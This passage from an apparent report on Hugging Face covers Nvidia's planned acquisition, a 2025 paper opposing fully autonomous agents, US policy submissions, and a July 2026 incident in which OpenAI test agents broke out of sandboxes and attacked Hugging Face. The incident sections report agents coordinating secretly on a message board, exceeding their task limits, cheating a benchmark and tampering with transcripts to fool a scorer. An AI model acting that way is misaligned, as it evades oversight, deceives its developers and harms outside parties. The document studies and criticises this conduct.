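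Open weights would give users some protection from Nvidia. Anyone who has downloaded a model can keep using it and publish it on another site. Nobody can recall the weights, which is dangerous when a model is harmful but also limits the power of whoever owns the platform. Future models would be less protected than existing ones, because Nvidia could still influence which new models people notice through search results and default settings, and most developers would prefer a site that already has 18 million users.

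Nvidia expects to complete its purchase of Hugging Face in the first half of 2027, if regulators agree. In October 2026, Justice Department officials were asking whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Their questions do not mean that they have found anything wrong or will try to block the deal. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned': Nvidia confirms $12.9bn Hugging Face deal* notes that Nvidia warned investors that government restrictions could harm the platform.

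Regulators could also turn Nvidia's general promises into specific conditions of the sale, such as equal treatment for rival chips in search results and default settings, with penalties for breaking them.

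## Autonomous agents and the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In February 2025, seventeen months before the attack on Hugging Face, four of the company's researchers argued that nobody should build AI agents that can act without any human control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli, 2025) defines an agent as software that makes plans to suit its situation in surroundings it cannot fully predict. The dangers described in the paper range from an emptied bank account to deaths caused by an autonomous weapon. The paper argues that the risks to people grow as they hand over more control, an argument that does not depend on believing AI could cause human extinction.

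### Five levels of autonomy

The paper sorts systems into five levels by how much the model decides. An imaginary travel assistant shows the difference.

| Level | What the model decides | What the travel assistant does | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Summarizes hotel reviews | People |
| Router | Which of the developer's paths the program follows | Sends a request to the flight page or the hotel page | People decide how functions work; the system decides when they run |
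| Tool call | Which tool to run and what to enter | Searches for flights on dates it has worked out | People decide what the functions do; the system decides how they run |
| Multi-step agent | Which step comes next and when to stop | Searches, compares and books until the trip is complete | People decide which functions exist; the system decides which to use, when and how |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to get past a booking site's limits | The system |

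Mitchell and colleagues object only to the last level, which they define as systems "capable of writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They think agents under partial human control can offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

To reach this view, they collected statements about agents from research, marketing, industry surveys and news articles, and identified 14 values that agents might serve or damage:

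- For nine of them, the risk rises with autonomy: accuracy, consistency, flexibility, humanlikeness, privacy, safety, security, trust and truthfulness.
- For the other five, more autonomy can bring both benefits and risks: assistiveness, efficiency, equity, relevance and sustainability.

Some risks come from the underlying language model and exist at every level of autonomy, but greater autonomy can make them worse. A false statement in a chatbot's answer misleads its reader, but if an agent makes the same mistake early in a long task, every later step may depend on it.

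The paper does not measure how often agents at each level cause harm, so its conclusion that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned judgment. The authors say they found no clear benefit of full autonomy, although they also say that agents become more helpful as they need less guidance. Their argument is strongest on security. At the first four levels, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can block its contact with outside systems. When an agent writes new code, developers can no longer foresee every way it might cause a breach.

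### What the paper shares with safety research

Mitchell and Luccioni had spent two years criticizing warnings about extinction, but their paper on agents uses some of the same ideas as those warnings. The authors warn that steps which look safe one at a time could combine to cause harm, and compare this to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips turns everything within reach into them. They also mention instrumental convergence, the theory that systems with very different goals would find many of the same steps useful, such as acquiring resources. They worry, too, that an agent might create a process that overrides its safeguards.

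In their conclusion, Mitchell and colleagues describe a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the mistake by checking one warning system against another. Critics of the 2023 extinction statement had objected to its comparison of AI with nuclear war. Mitchell and colleagues use the false alarm as a lesson about automation, without claiming that AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

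Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers adopt clear levels of autonomy, build reliable ways for people to override agents, and find ways to verify that agents stay within their limits. Many alignment researchers would agree. The main difference is that alignment researchers usually ask what goals a model has learned, while Mitchell and colleagues ask how much control people have given it. They doubt that current systems have agency in the philosophical sense, since nobody has shown that these systems have beliefs or desires. Their approach is closer to another kind of safety research that relies on external controls and security, described in The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

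### The break-in

The attack began during a test. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

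| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8–13 | During training, agents that cannot get the files they need start leaving notes for one another on a shared internal server |
| May 26 | By this date, agents have used the server to reach the internet; around the same time, an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
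| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic makes the server fail; staff find that someone has gained administrator-level access, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
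| July 21 | OpenAI makes its role public |

The agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's software and used login credentials that people had exposed online. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator access to one group of servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that they altered public models, datasets or applications.

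OpenAI had placed limits on these agents, so it did not intend to build a fully autonomous system as the 2025 paper defines one. But the agents wrote code that took them past those limits, which made them fully autonomous in practice. A ban on developing fully autonomous agents would therefore work only if developers could verify beforehand that their limits would hold.

Mitchell and colleagues also wanted people to be able to say "no" to an agent. OpenAI's staff could have done so on June 27 but let the test continue. Human control requires both a way to stop the system and someone who recognizes a problem and acts on it.

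### How Hugging Face used an open model

Hugging Face first spotted the attack with software that uses language models to pick out serious security alerts. It then had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked their requests because the log contained real attack commands. Mint's *OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face* reports that the security team turned to an open-weight Chinese model after a top American model's filters blocked the work.

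That model was GLM-5.2. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. The company ran the model on its own machines, so it did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log to another company.

This is a good practical example for supporters of open weights. A commercial provider could solve the first problem by giving approved security teams access to a model with fewer filters. But a team would still have to send the provider its confidential data, and might not get approval during an attack. However, attackers can also run open models, and Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

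When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know whether the attacker had used an open model or bypassed a commercial model's safeguards. In fact, the agents ran on OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI itself had turned off some of the safeguards. Keeping the models' weights private therefore did not protect outsiders from what the models did during testing.

### What the investigations found

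OpenAI attributes most of the attack to a research model that it never intended to release. The publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, so a safety rule based only on size might not have singled it out.

The company calls the agents' actions an unintended result of their attempts to solve the test. It acknowledges that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

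Three outsiders studied the agents' behavior. Two work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or roughly ten a minute, too many for a person to follow as they appeared.

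OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and only a small minority took part in the attack. But most agents never used the board, and of the 533 active on it while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined. Some acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

The test's design contributed to the attack. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into through the weakness the agent is supposed to use. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the correct answers. But they assumed in their written reasoning that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject any improperly obtained answer. No such scorer was in use, so they could have submitted the answers at once and received full marks.

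Hugging Face and the outside investigators disagree about why the agents chose Hugging Face. The company's technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly looking for information about the scorer. The investigators' explanation is better supported, because they could read what the agents had written as they worked, while Hugging Face had to infer the agents' purpose from activity on its own systems.

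Agents also tried to falsify those records. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, showed the wrong output for some commands because an agent had tampered with them. The tampering the investigators found was small and obvious, and in their written reasoning about it, the agents always described the scorer as the target, never people. The investigators could not rule out having missed more skillful tampering.

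### How independent was the investigation?

The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine, supplied the data and could remove nonpublic information from their report. They took no payment, and they say the report notes any information OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. To check whether the transcripts were complete, they traced 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that had sent them. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

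Other gaps were more serious. The investigators could not run the research model that had carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the model. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behavior arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems. On those subjects, the public has mainly OpenAI's account.

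There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze most of it, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They caught several of the model's errors and warn that they probably missed others. The broad findings are more reliable than any account of what one agent did, because message counts are easier to check than a summary of an agent's reasoning.

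The two reports were also incomplete. In September, other researchers found about 18,000 messages, dating back to May, that OpenAI agents had exchanged on an obscure German wiki, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*.

### A warning about loss of control

Bengio called the attack a "wake-up call" in a LinkedIn post quoted by The Indian Express. He pointed out that agents had cheated and deceived in controlled tests for months and were now doing so outside them. He expects more cyberattacks of this kind if developers continue as they are.

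Several people who work on AI safety agreed. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described the attack as the first that AI had conceived, designed and carried out (Toner (2026)). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety company Apollo Research, told CBS News that developers do not know how to build such agents safely. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who had no part in the investigation, called the attack a warning of failures that could "put humanity out of commission" if more capable models behaved in the same way.

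The evidence supports Hobbhahn better than Mallen. OpenAI had one of the world's best-equipped research teams, and it failed to contain its agents even after discovering an earlier breach. Mallen's claim also depends on what future models will be able to do and whether safeguards will improve as quickly.

Thomas Wolf, Hugging Face's co-founder, also spoke of a wake-up call, but about cybersecurity. He told the BBC that such attacks would become among the most common and that companies needed better defenses, according to Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*. His advice makes sense whatever the long-term danger from AI.

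### A failure by the developer

Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, replied to Bengio that it was a mistake to call an agent reckless. In her view, software that deceives people or evades its limits is evidence that its developer's testing and safeguards were inadequate. She argued that the choice of words affects which remedy people seek, because those who describe an agent as wanting or choosing something tend to look to alignment research, while those who focus on the company are more likely to ask for compulsory testing, incident reports and legal liability.

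The columnist Parmy Olson made a similar argument in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*. A popular account of the attack had described the agents as a civilization whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. Olson objected that such language hides OpenAI's failure to use proper safeguards or act on early warnings. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who once worked on safety engineering at OpenAI, said that basic engineering practices could have prevented the incident.

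OpenAI's own timeline is the best evidence for this view. Staff saw signs of trouble in May, investigated an alert in June and discovered a serious breach in early July. The company still restarted its tests two days after taking the compromised server offline. It had fixed the flaws it knew about, but the leaders in charge of incident response did not yet understand how important the message board was.

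The dispute has legal consequences. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. It warns that investigators who focus on the behavior of "rogue" agents could end up helping OpenAI's defense. The concern is reasonable, because a company may find it easier to excuse an accident nobody could have predicted. But OpenAI's agents had broken out before, which makes that excuse harder to use, whatever people call the agents.

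In *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, Fernández-Macías (2026) argues that the agents were obedient. He writes that they never chose their own goals and kept working on tasks that any independent being would have questioned. A few agents refused on ethical grounds to join the attack, but he treats this as random variation because other copies of the same models took part.

He is right that the agents were pursuing a goal people had given them. But their instructions also told them to use only one specified weakness, and they ignored that limit to get a better score. The paperclip maximizer is dangerous because it too pursues an assigned goal in ways its makers never wanted. An AI system can therefore escape human control without having desires of its own.

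Dignum and Bengio explain different parts of the same event. If OpenAI had stopped the tests in June and isolated them properly, Hugging Face would probably have been safe, so OpenAI bears responsibility for the attack. But better isolation would not have stopped the agents from trying to cheat. Companies would still have to find out why training produced that behavior before they could trust similar agents with internet access. Dignum herself wanted technical solutions to come with enforceable duties for companies.

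### Delangue's argument for openness

Delangue drew a different lesson, that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret," as quoted by the Cloud Security Alliance. He did not accuse OpenAI of malice.

The limits of the outside investigation support his July demand for complete records of what the agents did. Investigators who depend on a company for their data cannot easily discover what it has left out. With more complete records, other researchers could check the conclusions that Wijk and colleagues had to leave partly to an AI model. OpenAI would first have to remove passwords and any details that could help someone repeat the attack.

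The case for publishing the weights of the model behind the attack is much weaker. Publishing them would let outsiders test the model, which the investigators could not do, but it would also let criminals use it. The model had helped find previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI could let independent researchers test it under supervision without publishing the weights.

### Where the authors of the 2025 paper stand

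None of the paper's four authors appears to have commented on the attack in English, though in spring 2025 Pistilli had announced an MIT Technology Review article about agents, based on their research. The people who spoke for Hugging Face in July were mostly executives and technical staff. One of them, Adrien Carreira, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

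The paper fits parts of both readings. It holds people responsible for deciding how much control to give up, as Dignum does, and warns that agents may override their safeguards, as Bengio does. Any claim about which reading Mitchell or her coauthors prefer would be a guess. Luccioni had left the company by then, and her 2026 paper with LaCroix and Mallory criticized the use of words such as "agent" and "misaligned".

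### A present harm that safety researchers had predicted

After the July 2026 attack, a critic could no longer reasonably describe an AI agent's escape from its developer as speculation. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers, replace credentials and report a crime. The attack therefore belongs among the present harms that Mitchell and Luccioni have asked lawmakers to put first, though it is also the kind of failure that many people who fear extinction had predicted.

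Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had also reached outside networks during tests, though these incidents seem to have been smaller. A government can try to prevent such attacks without taking any position on extinction.

The attack did not show that AI could kill everyone, or even that OpenAI had permanently lost control. The agents never copied their weights to other computers, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out, so they still depended on OpenAI's machines. Many of them stopped at the same moment early on July 12, probably because an outside process shut them down. They were trying to pass a test and did little lasting damage. To cause a global catastrophe, agents would have to keep running after their developer tried to stop them, gain control of far more resources and find a way to kill huge numbers of people.

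The attack should still raise a skeptic's estimate of how likely the early steps are. It showed that agents can cooperate without permission, break explicit rules and go undetected by their developer for days. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have caught them. Independent tests with those safeguards on would show whether the danger is mostly confined to laboratories or could also come from agents that customers use.

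## What Hugging Face told United States policymakers

Hugging Face had been sending policy advice to Washington for four years when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Most of the advice concerned documentation, testing and access to computers. The company, Delangue and Mitchell made six major submissions between June 2023 and March 2025, and only Mitchell's 2024 Senate testimony mentions existential risk.

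### Audits, openness and rights in 2023

On June 12, 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, Hugging Face answered questions about AI accountability from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department. Jernite and Solaiman wrote the company's *Response to the U.S. National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s (NTIA) Request*. They worried that machine learning had turned from an academic subject, in which researchers compared results openly, into a product race in which companies tested their systems privately.

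Hugging Face asked for outside audits and a central, preferably public, collection of their results, so that auditors would not have to retest the same components. Jernite and Solaiman also supported a federal privacy law and a legal right for people to inspect automated decisions that affect them. They preferred updating existing laws to passing a single law on AI, and they warned against rules that would "enshrine the role of a few companies" in shaping the technology. The kind of license Altman supported could have had that effect, although Jernite and Solaiman did not mention it.

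Ten days later Delangue testified to the House Science Committee. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops voluntary technical standards, and for the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a program to give researchers computing power and data. He argued that access to models helps outsiders audit them and reduce their risks. For example, researchers at the University of Maryland had used Meta's open model OPT to develop a watermark for machine-written text. He conceded that a fully open system can attract malicious actors, and recommended gating, documentation and moderation in response.

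In his spoken statement to the US House, Hugging Face's CEO called open-source AI "extremely aligned with the American values and interests," as quoted in VentureBeat's *Hugging Face CEO tells US House open source AI is extremely aligned*. The company was already appealing to national interest under President Biden.

Mitchell spoke to House Democrats on July 26 at a discussion of AI's risks. In *Opening Thoughts of Margaret Mitchell* (2023), she warned about people trusting false medical or legal answers, personalized manipulation on a huge scale, and subtle racism and sexism in model outputs. She recommended starting with people's rights and designing a system to respect them. She thought this approach suited models built for a specific task, whereas developers of "general" models choose a technology first and try to add values later.

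Mitchell's advice differed from the company's in one respect. Jernite and Solaiman had told NTIA that it was unrealistic to make developers understand the full social effects of a technology that was spreading so fast. Mitchell told the Democrats that some companies wrongly claim that nobody can foresee harm well. The two positions are compatible if outsiders help developers anticipate those effects, as all three recommended. But a legislator who agreed with Mitchell would probably hold companies responsible for more of the harm they failed to predict.

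None of the three submissions mentions extinction, even to deny that it could happen. Delangue's omission is unsurprising because the committee's subject was innovation. Mitchell's is more revealing, since her audience had asked about risks and the extinction statement had been published only eight weeks earlier. She had already criticized such warnings in the press, but she described other harms to lawmakers.

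NTIA received about 1,447 comments, according to the Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023). The agency later concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* that developers must be able to assure others that their systems deserve trust, and face consequences when they do not. Jernite and Solaiman would agree, but with so many comments, the shared conclusion does not show that their comment changed anyone's mind.

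### The 2024 inquiry into open weights

In 2024 NTIA asked whether the government should restrict the release of weights for "dual-use foundation models". Biden's executive order on AI had defined these as powerful models that could seriously threaten security, including, for example, models that evade human control. Hugging Face therefore had an obvious opportunity to discuss loss of control as one route to extinction.

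NTIA asked which risks were the most severe and which the most likely, and Hugging Face (2024) named nonconsensual intimate imagery as the "most serious and pressing". It based this on how new and scalable the harm was, how much openness contributed to it and how badly it hurt people. The answer shows which danger the company wanted officials to deal with first. It does not deny the risk of extinction, which could rank low on these combined criteria while being far more severe.

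The company also explained when publishing weights makes misuse easier than offering the same model online. It listed three conditions:

- the attacker needs to retrain the model in a way the online service does not allow
- software can easily recognize the malicious content
- the service's safeguards withstand simple attempts to get around them

The reasoning is that an online service protects people only if it would stop the attacker. A fraudulent email can look like ordinary business email, so the service may let it through, and publishing the weights then adds little risk. A request for help with a biological weapon is usually easier to recognize, so by the company's own test, publishing a model that could give such help might add a great deal of risk. The company's comments gave this risk much less attention than sexual images.

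Biden's order used a threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations to identify models for extra scrutiny. Hugging Face replied that no single number reliably measures what a model can do, and that the most worrying models for intimate images and voice cloning fell well below the proposed thresholds. It suggested starting with voluntary reports on tests that others could repeat, and requiring transparency for all commercial products. This is a good objection to using computation as the only test, but regulators could still use a threshold to decide which models to examine first.

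Hugging Face presented its moderation as an example of good governance and said it had acted against models that copied a person's voice or likeness without consent. But in July 2025, journalists found about 5,000 models for making images of real people on the platform.

In its July 2024 report, NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, and that officials collect evidence, watch for new dangers and be ready to act. Hugging Face got the immediate policy it preferred, but the report left room for restrictions later. Other technology companies and many academics had also defended open weights, so the match between Hugging Face's comments and the recommendation does not show that the company influenced the agency. Records of the agency's deliberations might show whose arguments mattered.

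### California's SB 1047

California came closer than the federal government to making developers legally responsible for catastrophic risks. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and addressed "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would have required developers to test for these dangers, take precautions and be able to shut down a model under their control.

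Supporters argued that only the developer can test a model before release and that voluntary promises were not enough. Hinton and Bengio backed the bill. A California Assembly committee called it a strong framework for oversight and said the danger was that people might lose control of autonomous AI, which could end in "human extinction". The committee's version included outside audits from 2028.

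On August 8, 2024, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote to Wiener to ask for major changes. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a nonprofit that builds open language models. They praised the bill's plan for CalCompute, a public computing service, and said they supported effective regulation. They did not discuss extinction, but they made four objections:

- The bill asked developers for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm without saying clearly what would count.
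- Developers would have to answer for versions of their models that other people had altered.
- From 2027 a new state office could decide which models the law covered. Computing was advancing so quickly that the original threshold might soon include universities and startups.
- The definition of an open-source model left out many models that developers publish with legal or technical limits on their use.

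The three organizations compared the second demand to making a word processor's developer guarantee that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. The comparison is fair for harms that a model barely makes easier, but the bill was about models that might teach an inexperienced criminal how to attack a power station, which a word processor does not do. The bill's supporters could say that a developer who cannot control what others do with a model should test it more carefully before publishing it. Still, the organizations were right that an open developer would find the demand harder to meet than a company that can monitor its users.

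The fourth request is awkward because Hugging Face suggested in its letter consulting the Open Source Initiative, whose definition BLOOM's license does not meet. The company was in effect asking California for a broader definition than the Initiative's.

A week later, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a more familiar legal standard, and dropped the proposed office, leaving a board to oversee the thresholds. The letter may have helped, but Anthropic, a bigger company, had also asked them in July to drop the office, and its request is at least as good an explanation.

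Hugging Face itself held that the bill needed substantial changes. The AI Alliance, a coalition that IBM and Meta launched with Hugging Face among its first members and collaborators, went further in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. Mozilla (2024) also issued a critical statement, in its own name alone, after the legislature passed the bill on August 29. Neither statement can be taken as Hugging Face's view.

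Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Hugging Face had made a similar point to NTIA, but Newsom's reason could also justify regulating more models, which the three organizations had not asked for.

### Mitchell's Senate testimony

Mitchell testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 17, while the bill was on Newsom's desk. In *Written Testimony* (Mitchell, 2024), she said she was appearing as a researcher. As an example of "world-wide existential harm," she described a model that activates weapons while producing false explanations that it has not. She took no side on whether existential risk or present harms should come first, because she believed much the same remedies would help with both.

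As one remedy, Mitchell proposed that developers anticipate who might use a system, how they might use it and whom it might affect. She gave the senators a chart that divides people into users and those affected, including people the developer did not expect, and divides uses into intended, unintended and out of scope. A developer fills in each box before building anything. For a face-matching system, an intended user might be an airline checking passports and an unintended one might be a stalker. The method depends on the imagination of whoever fills in the chart, which is one reason Mitchell thinks people who have suffered discrimination should take part.

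She also wanted Congress to protect technology workers who report dangerous or dishonest practices. Finance workers can go to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but AI workers have no equivalent office. She considered existing protections almost meaningless because a company can easily punish a worker for reporting and give another reason. The proposal would help with both kinds of risk, because workers could report a biased hiring system or agents that escaped a test if they thought managers were ignoring the escape.

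Her other requests included fair results across protected groups, credit and payment for creators, and redress for people AI has harmed. She advised lawmakers to specify what companies must demonstrate and let the companies decide how. She also advised against requiring "accuracy" specifically, because other measures may matter more, such as how many real cases a cancer screening system finds.

### The change of emphasis in 2025

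President Trump took office in January 2025 and ordered his officials to write an AI Action Plan. Hugging Face sent its advice, *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), on March 14. Ghosh, Jernite and Solaiman signed it, and two of them had also written the accountability comments of 2023.

The new document has a different tone. In 2023 and 2024 the company told NTIA it was "based in the U.S. and France". Hugging Face (2025) describes it only as a "U.S. company" and argues that open source can secure American leadership. The document does not mention discrimination or intimate imagery, and it again omits extinction. The table compares its main requests with earlier ones.

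| Subject | Mitchell, 2023–2024 | Company, 2023–2024 | Company, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Required throughout development, with secret details for approved auditors | Required for commercial products | Standards for systems that affect security |
| Testing | Fair results across protected groups | Outside audits and a shared collection of results | Shared tests of performance and reliability |
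| Individual rights | Redress, creators' rights, protection for whistleblowers | Privacy law and a right to inspect decisions | Clear rules on consent and anonymity in shared data |
| Public resources | Research grants, NIST and NAIRR | NIST and NAIRR | A larger NAIRR and public computers for open-source projects |
| Open release | No specific protection requested | Caution about computing thresholds | Priority for open systems in security policy |

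Mitchell did not ask senators to protect open weights, although her employer, Hugging Face, depends on them. She and the company agreed on public computing, research and documentation. Jernite and Ghosh are also ethics researchers, so the difference between Mitchell and the company depends partly on whether someone was speaking as an individual or for Hugging Face.

The 2025 comments keep some of the researchers' concerns but word them differently. They support federal measurements of AI's efficiency and suggest giving models a rating like the Energy Star label on appliances, a proposal that closely resembles Luccioni's AI Energy Score. They cite scarce electricity and high costs for small companies as reasons, without mentioning climate change.

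The economic case is weaker. The document says that $4 billion invested in open systems could produce $8 trillion in value, a multiplier of about 2,000. The underlying study estimated that rewriting existing open-source software once would cost about $4 billion, and that companies would spend $8.8 trillion if each had to rewrite what it used. The ratio reflects how widely this software is shared, so it cannot be used to predict the return on another $4 billion of investment.

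The change of emphasis could reflect political caution, but the government was also asking different questions. NTIA had asked about accountability, while Trump's officials asked how America could lead. Five of the nine American items dated after January 2025 in Hugging Face's policy list concern scientific research or AI research plans. But no question required the company to stop mentioning France, which suggests that it was also adapting to its audience. VentureBeat's *Hugging Face submits open source blueprint* noted that the company's argument still differed from the calls for minimal regulation that were becoming common in Washington.

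### What the Action Plan adopted

The administration published its plan in July 2025. The section on open-source and open-weight models calls them valuable for innovation and research, leaves release decisions to developers, and supports better access to computing, including through NAIRR. Hugging Face had wanted most of this.

The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. Hugging Face had praised the framework in its comments, and Mitchell and Luccioni had spent years trying to bring these subjects into AI policy. The company thus got support for open models from a plan that also weakened official attention to present harms. The administration ordered the removal for political reasons, and fear of extinction played no part in it.

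The White House (2025) published more than 10,000 comments on the plan, many from people and companies that also supported open models. Officials had their own reason to support open models, because Chinese developers were releasing strong ones. Better evidence of Hugging Face's influence would be an unusual request that the government adopted, or an official's account of how the text changed. The plan did not include energy ratings for models, one of the company's more distinctive proposals.

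### The 2026 kill-switch bill

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to require off switches for powerful AI. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the attack as evidence that the danger is "no longer theoretical". However, the draft bill on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

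The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that offers a system online, if the computing used to develop the system would cost more than $100 million and the company and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to cut off users, stop the model from running and report a serious incident within 15 days. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown after such an incident. An appeal would not suspend the order, and the company could be fined up to $20 million for each day it disobeyed.

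Supporters of the bill argue that no current law guarantees that a developer can stop its own system. Lieu said that AI can "even resist human intervention", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that customers will trust agents with more important work if somebody can switch them off. ControlAI, a campaign group, called the bill a good step but wanted more work on the risk of extinction. The bill does not mention extinction, so people who doubt that risk can still support it.

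The bill probably would not have prevented the July attack. OpenAI could already stop its tests, but its staff let them continue. They discovered a serious breach on July 4–5, and a report 15 days later would have reached the government on July 19–20, about a week after the agents broke into Hugging Face. The bill also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the attack was part of a test, and the government could reply that the test ended when the agents entered another company's servers. Congress could remove the doubt by covering any test that harms outsiders.

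A company that publishes a model's weights can shut down its own service, but not the copies on other people's computers. Under the bill, officials are to consider how developers make weights available when updating the definitions each year, but the bill does not specify whether publishing weights should bring a model under the law or exempt it. Lieu's public argument has been about closed models. In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from his office, he said that "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies.

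Hugging Face's position on the bill is unknown. Lieu's office did not name it among the supporters, and its list of policy documents ends four months before the bill. With about $150 million in revenue in 2025, Hugging Face would fall well below the threshold on its own. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, the two companies' revenue from the same AI system would count together, which could bring some hosted services under the law.

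Mitchell and her coauthors had asked in 2025 for reliable ways to override agents, so the bill would meet one of their demands, at least for large commercial services. It would do less to satisfy Delangue, who wanted OpenAI to release its full records of the attack. After a shutdown order, a company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records for government inspectors, but freedom-of-information requests would not cover the nonpublic information the company submits.

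## Hugging Face at the 2025 Paris AI Action Summit

Hugging Face took part in the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. France had organized the summit partly to promote French AI, and a month later Hugging Face described itself to the White House as a "U.S. company". The agenda included energy use and open models, which Hugging Face's researchers had worked on for years, and the company signed the final declaration.

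### From safety to opportunity

Kahn explained in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter* (2025) that the first two summits, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024, dealt mainly with existential risk and other catastrophes, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. The French government also wanted to discuss job losses and discriminatory algorithms, and to spend more time on what AI could do for science, the economy and culture.

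The summit's program had five themes, according to France Diplomatie's *AI Action Summit*: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 800 people from governments, companies, research and nonprofits had met in preparatory groups since the summer of 2024. Critics of the big AI companies also took part, including Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who gave the opening talk at the French Ministry for the Ecological Transition's *Forum pour l'IA durable* on February 11, according to the forum's program.

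The summit's wider agenda suited French industrial policy. President Emmanuel Macron hoped to use the event to promote French leadership on AI, Neuillé wrote in *From Safety To Action* (2025). France had already spent about €2.5 billion under its national AI strategy, according to the summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. The press kit also lists Hugging Face among France's "top champions", despite the company's New York origins.

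In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, Stanford political scientist Rob Reich described a shift "away from AI risk and safety to AI opportunity and national self-interest." He attributed the shift to France's ambition, the open-source movement and the breakthrough of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Hugging Face is part of the open-source movement, but so are many larger organizations.

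### What Hugging Face did in Paris

The company's involvement ranged from a project that its own staff had built to a party.

| Activity | Hugging Face's part | Kind of involvement |
|---|---|---|
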